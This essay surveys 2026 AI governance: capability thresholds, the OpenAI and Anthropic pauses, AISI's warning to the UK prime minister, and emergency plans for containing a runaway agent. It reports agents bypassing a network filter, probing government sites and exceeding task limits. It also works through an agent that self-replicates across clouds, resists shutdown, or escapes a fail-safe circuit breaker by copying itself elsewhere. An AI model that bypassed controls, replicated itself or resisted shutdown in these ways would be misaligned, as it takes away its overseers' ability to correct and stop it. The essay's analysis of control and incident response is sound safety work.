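In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes one of Anthropic's thresholds as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

In August, Anthropic said it was below this line, but METR doubted this. According to Brinsa, METR used figures from the private version of Anthropic's report to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, read her colleagues' later assessment and thought the company had already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

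In November, while preparing to sell shares, Anthropic changed its position on whether it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the change through the company's documents. Anthropic first warned in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it stated in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that this model had not met the threshold, though with some uncertainty. The next day, it announced in a second amendment that the company had met it, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card is about a single model and the amendment is about the direction of the company's research.

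Better measurement might not have settled whether Anthropic had reached the threshold of a twofold speedup. METR's estimate was close enough to two that the true figure could lie on either side, and the answer also depends on whether to count the whole speedup or only the part that AI causes. If METR's guess about AI's share is right, Anthropic would have sped up by a factor of about 1.2 without AI, so AI has multiplied the pace by 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7. Someone who counts only AI's part could therefore say that Anthropic is still below the threshold, even if the whole speedup has reached two.

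Anthropic was sensible to base its decision on the models it expected, because stronger security takes months to build and would come late if the company waited for certainty. But the threshold required security and monitoring. If it had required a halt, the same ambiguity would have allowed the company to continue.

According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei now wants a public agency, such as CAISSI, to set capability thresholds, and he wants regulators to be able to block releases, training runs or internal use. He doesn't propose specific values for the thresholds. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports the idea of mandatory risk reports but doubts that they would bind a company that wanted to evade them. He notes that Anthropic already keeps a framework for California's law alongside its own policy.

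### The pauses and delays of 2026

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It announced on 18 August that it had paused this training for two weeks. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the pause covered work to prepare its latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

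The September pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites.

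Later that month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Internal tests had found that the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of its tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The decision was close to what advocates of testing had hoped for in 2023. OpenAI lost one version and perhaps two months, since by late November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz's *AI #196* lists among that month's new models.

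Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November, moving the initial training of its next model from November to January. The delay will last at least six weeks, and the company may extend it if safety work hasn't progressed enough by then. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated that weekend, though the company hadn't confirmed them and some experts thought them overblown.

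| Announced or reported | Developer's response | What prompted it | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI pauses part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks | The attack on Hugging Face | After an incident |
| By 25 September | OpenAI pauses training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent that got past a network filter; in another account, agents that probed government sites | After an incident |
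| 28 September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests | Precaution, after a bad test result |
| 30 November | Anthropic delays its next model by at least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei | Precaution |
| 30 November | Anthropic tries a 14-day wait before a new model helps to build its successors | The pace of AI-assisted research | Precaution |

Amodei calls six weeks substantial because US companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. On those figures, the delay uses up about 12% to 23% of the lead. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security, in addition to dozens it had already moved. The company's shares closed 15.9% higher that day. One day's trading is weak evidence against the idea that shareholders will always force a company to hurry.

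The 14-day wait is narrower. After training a model that advances the state of the art, Anthropic will wait two weeks before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. The company presents this as an experiment. For legislation, Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days, with an exception for safety work. An agency could extend the wait.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that a runaway process might take six more generations of models. Six 14-day waits would then add 84 days, compared with 360 to 540 days under the legal proposal.

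The length of the wait also limits what testers can do. The two weeks in Anthropic's trial is much longer than the three days Apollo Research had for GPT-6 Astra. But the evaluation whose cost was estimated earlier would take 48 days at 100 simultaneous runs, which is too long for Anthropic's trial, though it would fit within the proposed legal wait.

### AISI's letter to the prime minister

On 29 November, AISI's directors wrote to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, and AISI published the letter the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read out its main conclusion to a parliamentary committee: "we believe, though remain highly uncertain", that on the current course AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

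The directors gave two reasons, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The first was that companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, so recursive self-improvement had come "a lot closer in recent months". The second was that current safety techniques have significant limitations, and there is no reliable evidence that they will be adequate for much more capable systems. HeadTopics' *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern* also reports the claim that no known method fully ensures that models always act as their developers intend.

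The claim that safety techniques are weak has stronger support than the warning about speed, because AISI has watched models break their limits in its own tests, while the warning is a forecast. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* supports the forecast with the shrinking doubling time of AISI's cyber tasks, which had fallen below five months by February. But those tasks measure hacking, and a model can become a better hacker without becoming a better AI researcher. METR's assessment of Anthropic is more direct evidence on whether models are becoming better AI researchers, though it covers only one company.

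Burnham responded within a day, mainly with diplomacy. He wants the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Under its four principles, people would keep control of AI systems, developers would be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts would check their work, and AI would serve the public good. He also offered AISI's expertise to other countries. He had spoken to Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on 28 November and planned to speak to OpenAI's Sam Altman.

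At home, a forthcoming cyber security bill will require providers of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and will extend the rules to data centres. This should help when an agent attacks a hospital or a water company, but it will do much less about the danger described in the letter, which starts inside AI companies. The G20 leaders don't meet until November 2027, and Burnham accepted that the world couldn't wait that long to act. If Anthropic keeps up the pace METR estimated, by then it will have made progress that would have taken nearly two years at its earlier pace.

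### An emergency plan

Companies and governments have had time to think in their responses so far. If a system were already spreading, they would need a plan made beforehand. Gruetzemacher summarises two RAND studies from 2025 on preparing for such an emergency. Somani and colleagues focus on getting organisations ready and able to work together, while Boudreaux and colleagues set out the institutions and governance that a response would need.

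Suppose a developer's monitor reports at three in the morning that an agent has started copies of itself on machines at two cloud companies in different countries.

Staff first try to confirm the alarm by looking for an innocent explanation, such as a scheduled backup, and comparing the developer's logs with the cloud companies' logs. They also try to find out whether the agent is resisting them. Gruetzemacher expects that people may not reach high confidence quickly, so a plan has to allow some action while they are still unsure.

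**Contain.** Gruetzemacher sorts containment measures into three classes by how much ordinary life they interrupt, and recommends different ones for accidents and for hostile systems:

| Class | Accident | Hostile system |
|---|---|---|
| 0: little effect on infrastructure | Automatic cut-offs, sandboxes, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems |
| 1: serious restrictions | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, division of national networks | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, an international response |
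| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Shutdowns across several countries at once | Shutdown of power and production, despite catastrophic side effects |

A single developer or data centre can carry out class 0 measures. Gruetzemacher thinks an incident too big for one data centre will probably involve many, so responders may have to jump from a small measure to a very large one. In the example, the developer already needs help from two other companies.

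Automatic circuit breakers suit accidents because they act at once and reset easily. If the system is hostile, people should authorise each step of the response and keep it in place until they have checked that it worked. Companies can install circuit breakers now with little political difficulty, but preparing to shut down a country's networks requires authority at the level of national security.

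The developer notifies the cloud companies, anyone whose machines the agent has entered, and the governments concerned. These notifications are often late. OpenAI knew about the Medicare incident for at least ten days before the Australian government did.

If the copies are attacking computers in another country, that country's government also needs to know that no state ordered the attack. The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for this purpose in September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomes it as an incident reporting hotline. According to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the two governments also agreed to hold talks on AI, with the next exchange due by November.

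A hotline could stop a government from mistaking a runaway agent's attack for an act of war, but officials can pass on only what the agent's developer has found out. OpenAI took about nine days to connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face. During that time, the US government could not have told the Chinese government whose agents they were.

Companies need to coordinate their responses. If one cloud company deletes its copies of an AI system at once while another waits for its lawyers, the surviving copies could start new ones. Mengesha argues that safety policies neglect this problem because they concentrate on preventing failures inside one company. Everyone benefits from preparing for a shared emergency, but the burden falls on whoever has to keep staff on standby or slow down. Each company therefore has a reason to leave the work to others.

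His remedy is a public register of responses. An independent panel would write scenarios, including one in which a model copies itself out of a company but fails to improve itself. Developers, cloud providers, operators of essential services and government agencies would each file a plan stating what they would do, at what point and with what resources. The authority running the register would look for gaps and conflicts. In the example, it would have discovered beforehand that one provider could act within minutes while the other needed a court order.

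Mengesha thinks such openness might improve coordination even without binding commitments. He cites experiments on climate cooperation, in which people stopped contributing to a common fund when they didn't know where the threshold for catastrophe was, even though they preferred to cooperate. Knowing what others will do should help, but a filed plan is easy to write and may be hard to follow in a crisis. He therefore suggests an arrangement that nobody has tried for AI, in which companies also put up money that they would lose if they failed to act when their own conditions were met.

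**Restore.** Once responders have removed the threat, Gruetzemacher recommends restarting computers in a limited "safe mode" to check them. Replacing the affected machines is the surest method, but he doubts anyone would pay for this except after a disaster. He would judge a recovery partly by whether governments can still function and people still have real choices about their future.

### Lessons from reactors and epidemics

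Mengesha borrows mechanisms from older fields. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard vocabulary for classifying incidents, so countries don't have to argue about terms during an emergency. The International Health Regulations require governments to report certain health threats within a fixed time. In the United States, a designated agency for each essential sector brings companies together to share information.

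The nuclear comparison is most useful as a model for a shared vocabulary. If every developer used the same scale, a government could tell a minor escape from a serious one without first learning each company's terms. The comparison is less useful for containment. A damaged reactor stays in place and its operators can measure the radiation around it, while an agent's copies may be in several countries. One failure may also belong to several categories at once, as in Mengesha's example of a cyberattack that disables a biology laboratory's safety procedures.

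Epidemics are a closer analogy to AI incidents in two respects. They cross borders, and a country that reports an outbreak early may suffer for doing so, as an AI company may when it reports a breach. A mandatory deadline helps in both cases because it takes away the choice of whether to report. But no company owns a virus or treats its workings as a trade secret, so researchers in many countries can study a sample. Another difference is that a capable AI agent might read the emergency plan.

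Both fields also had decades of accidents and outbreaks to learn from. AI institutions can't wait until they have similar experience. They can run exercises instead, but only for failures that someone has imagined.

### Can people switch it off?

Emergency plans assume that shutdown works. In *Frontier AI Risks: A Practical Way Forward*, the Alan Turing Institute concluded that an AI "kill switch" is still a metaphor and not a proven engineering solution, according to Qazinform's *Turing Institute urges action on frontier AI risks*. Researchers have not yet established whether people can safely shut down systems in use, or what evidence would prove it.

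Shutting down an agent is harder than stopping one program on one machine, because the operator must find every copy, end the processes it started, cancel its passwords and access keys, and prevent anything from restarting it. The people who rely on the agent also need another way to do their work. OpenAI took 23 days from its first alarm to shut down the ExploitGym test completely, even though the agents had started on its own computers. Much of that delay came from human decisions, so better shutdown tools would have removed only part of it.

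Gruetzemacher wants circuit breakers to fail safe, disconnecting the system if they break or someone tampers with them. For example, an agent's computer might need a fresh signed permission every ten minutes and stop without one. An agent that blocked the signal would only stop itself, but it could still escape by copying itself to a machine that didn't require permission. A failure in the permission service would also stop every harmless agent that depends on it, which might be unacceptable in a hospital.

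Drills could supply some of the missing evidence that a shutdown would work. By the rule of three, 60 successful shutdowns in a row would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 5%, at 95% confidence, if the drills were independent and resembled a real emergency. An agent that cooperates in drills might resist when it has something to lose, so engineers would also have to test the switch in a closed network against agents instructed to resist it.

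### The cost of a false alarm

A false alarm can stop useful work, and at the highest class of containment it could kill people by cutting off power, food or medical care. How sure responders need to be depends on the measure. If it costs *C*, the danger would cause a loss *L*, and the measure has a chance *e* of preventing that loss, then acting is worthwhile on average when the probability of danger *p* satisfies

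*p* > *C* / (*e* × *L*)

With invented figures, the required probability varies enormously:

| Measure | Cost | Loss at stake | Chance it works | Act if danger is likelier than |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Suspend one agent for an hour | $10,000 | $10m | 90% | 0.1% |
| Stop a training run for a week | $20m | $1bn | 70% | 3% |
| Shut down a group of data centres for a day | $2bn | $20bn | 50% | 20% |
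| Cut a country's power for a week | $200bn | $1tn | 40% | 50% |

A program can suspend an agent on slight evidence, but nobody should let one cut off a country's electricity. Gruetzemacher likewise considers automatic triggers generally unsuitable for the most drastic measures, except in extreme cases where people have lost the ability to act.

The formula leaves out the effect of one alarm on the next. If a company stops training whenever the probability of danger reaches 3%, about 32 in 33 stops at that level will be false alarms, even though each was reasonable. Mengesha warns that false alarms damage credibility and create pressure to relax the rules. A company could reduce these effects by telling staff in advance how often it expects to be wrong, and by making small stops cause so little disruption that nobody minds them.

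### The argument over slowing down

Emergency measures deal with a danger that has already appeared. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies should also improve their models more slowly, so that safety work can keep up. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed.

One objection is that people could die waiting for cures that a delay holds back. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a six-week delay held up all of that progress, it would lengthen the wait by 1% to 2%. A ten-year slowdown could at least double the wait, and many people would die in the meantime. But medical research can continue during a slowdown. Anthropic's 14-day rule,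 for example, restricts only the use of a new model to make stronger models, so the model can still be used to work on diseases.

Others distrust the companies' motives. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers, including Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI. According to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), critics replied that the industry could stop the work itself, or that it wanted rules that would suit the largest companies. The suspicion is reasonable, but a rule can help a company and still make the public safer. Amodei's proposed law would apply only to frontier developers, not smaller ones, which answers part of the complaint.

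The argument against asking one company to pause alone is that its pause does little if the others continue. Fudan University describes a proposal for leading laboratories in several countries to pause together, under the same conditions and with effective verification. Companies that agree to slow down may break competition law, so Amodei wants limited exemptions for safety agreements, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*.

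Competition with China is the hardest objection to slowing down. Amodei considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He would slow down only as far as the American lead permits, and would protect that lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips and foreign data centres. He also wants an agreement with China, but warns that an authoritarian government might secretly break it. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger than Amodei says, and the objection therefore weaker.

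Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, instead wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate a joint slowdown. He expects that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than any American lead would last. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

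Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long safety research will take. If a year or two is enough, the lead over China might cover most of that time, and a pause that let China catch up would not be worth it. If the research takes ten years, no lead is long enough, and an agreement with China becomes necessary even if it is hard to verify. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. Mowshowitz asks why anyone should expect the company to recognise that in time, and whether Amodei would support a pause that included everyone.
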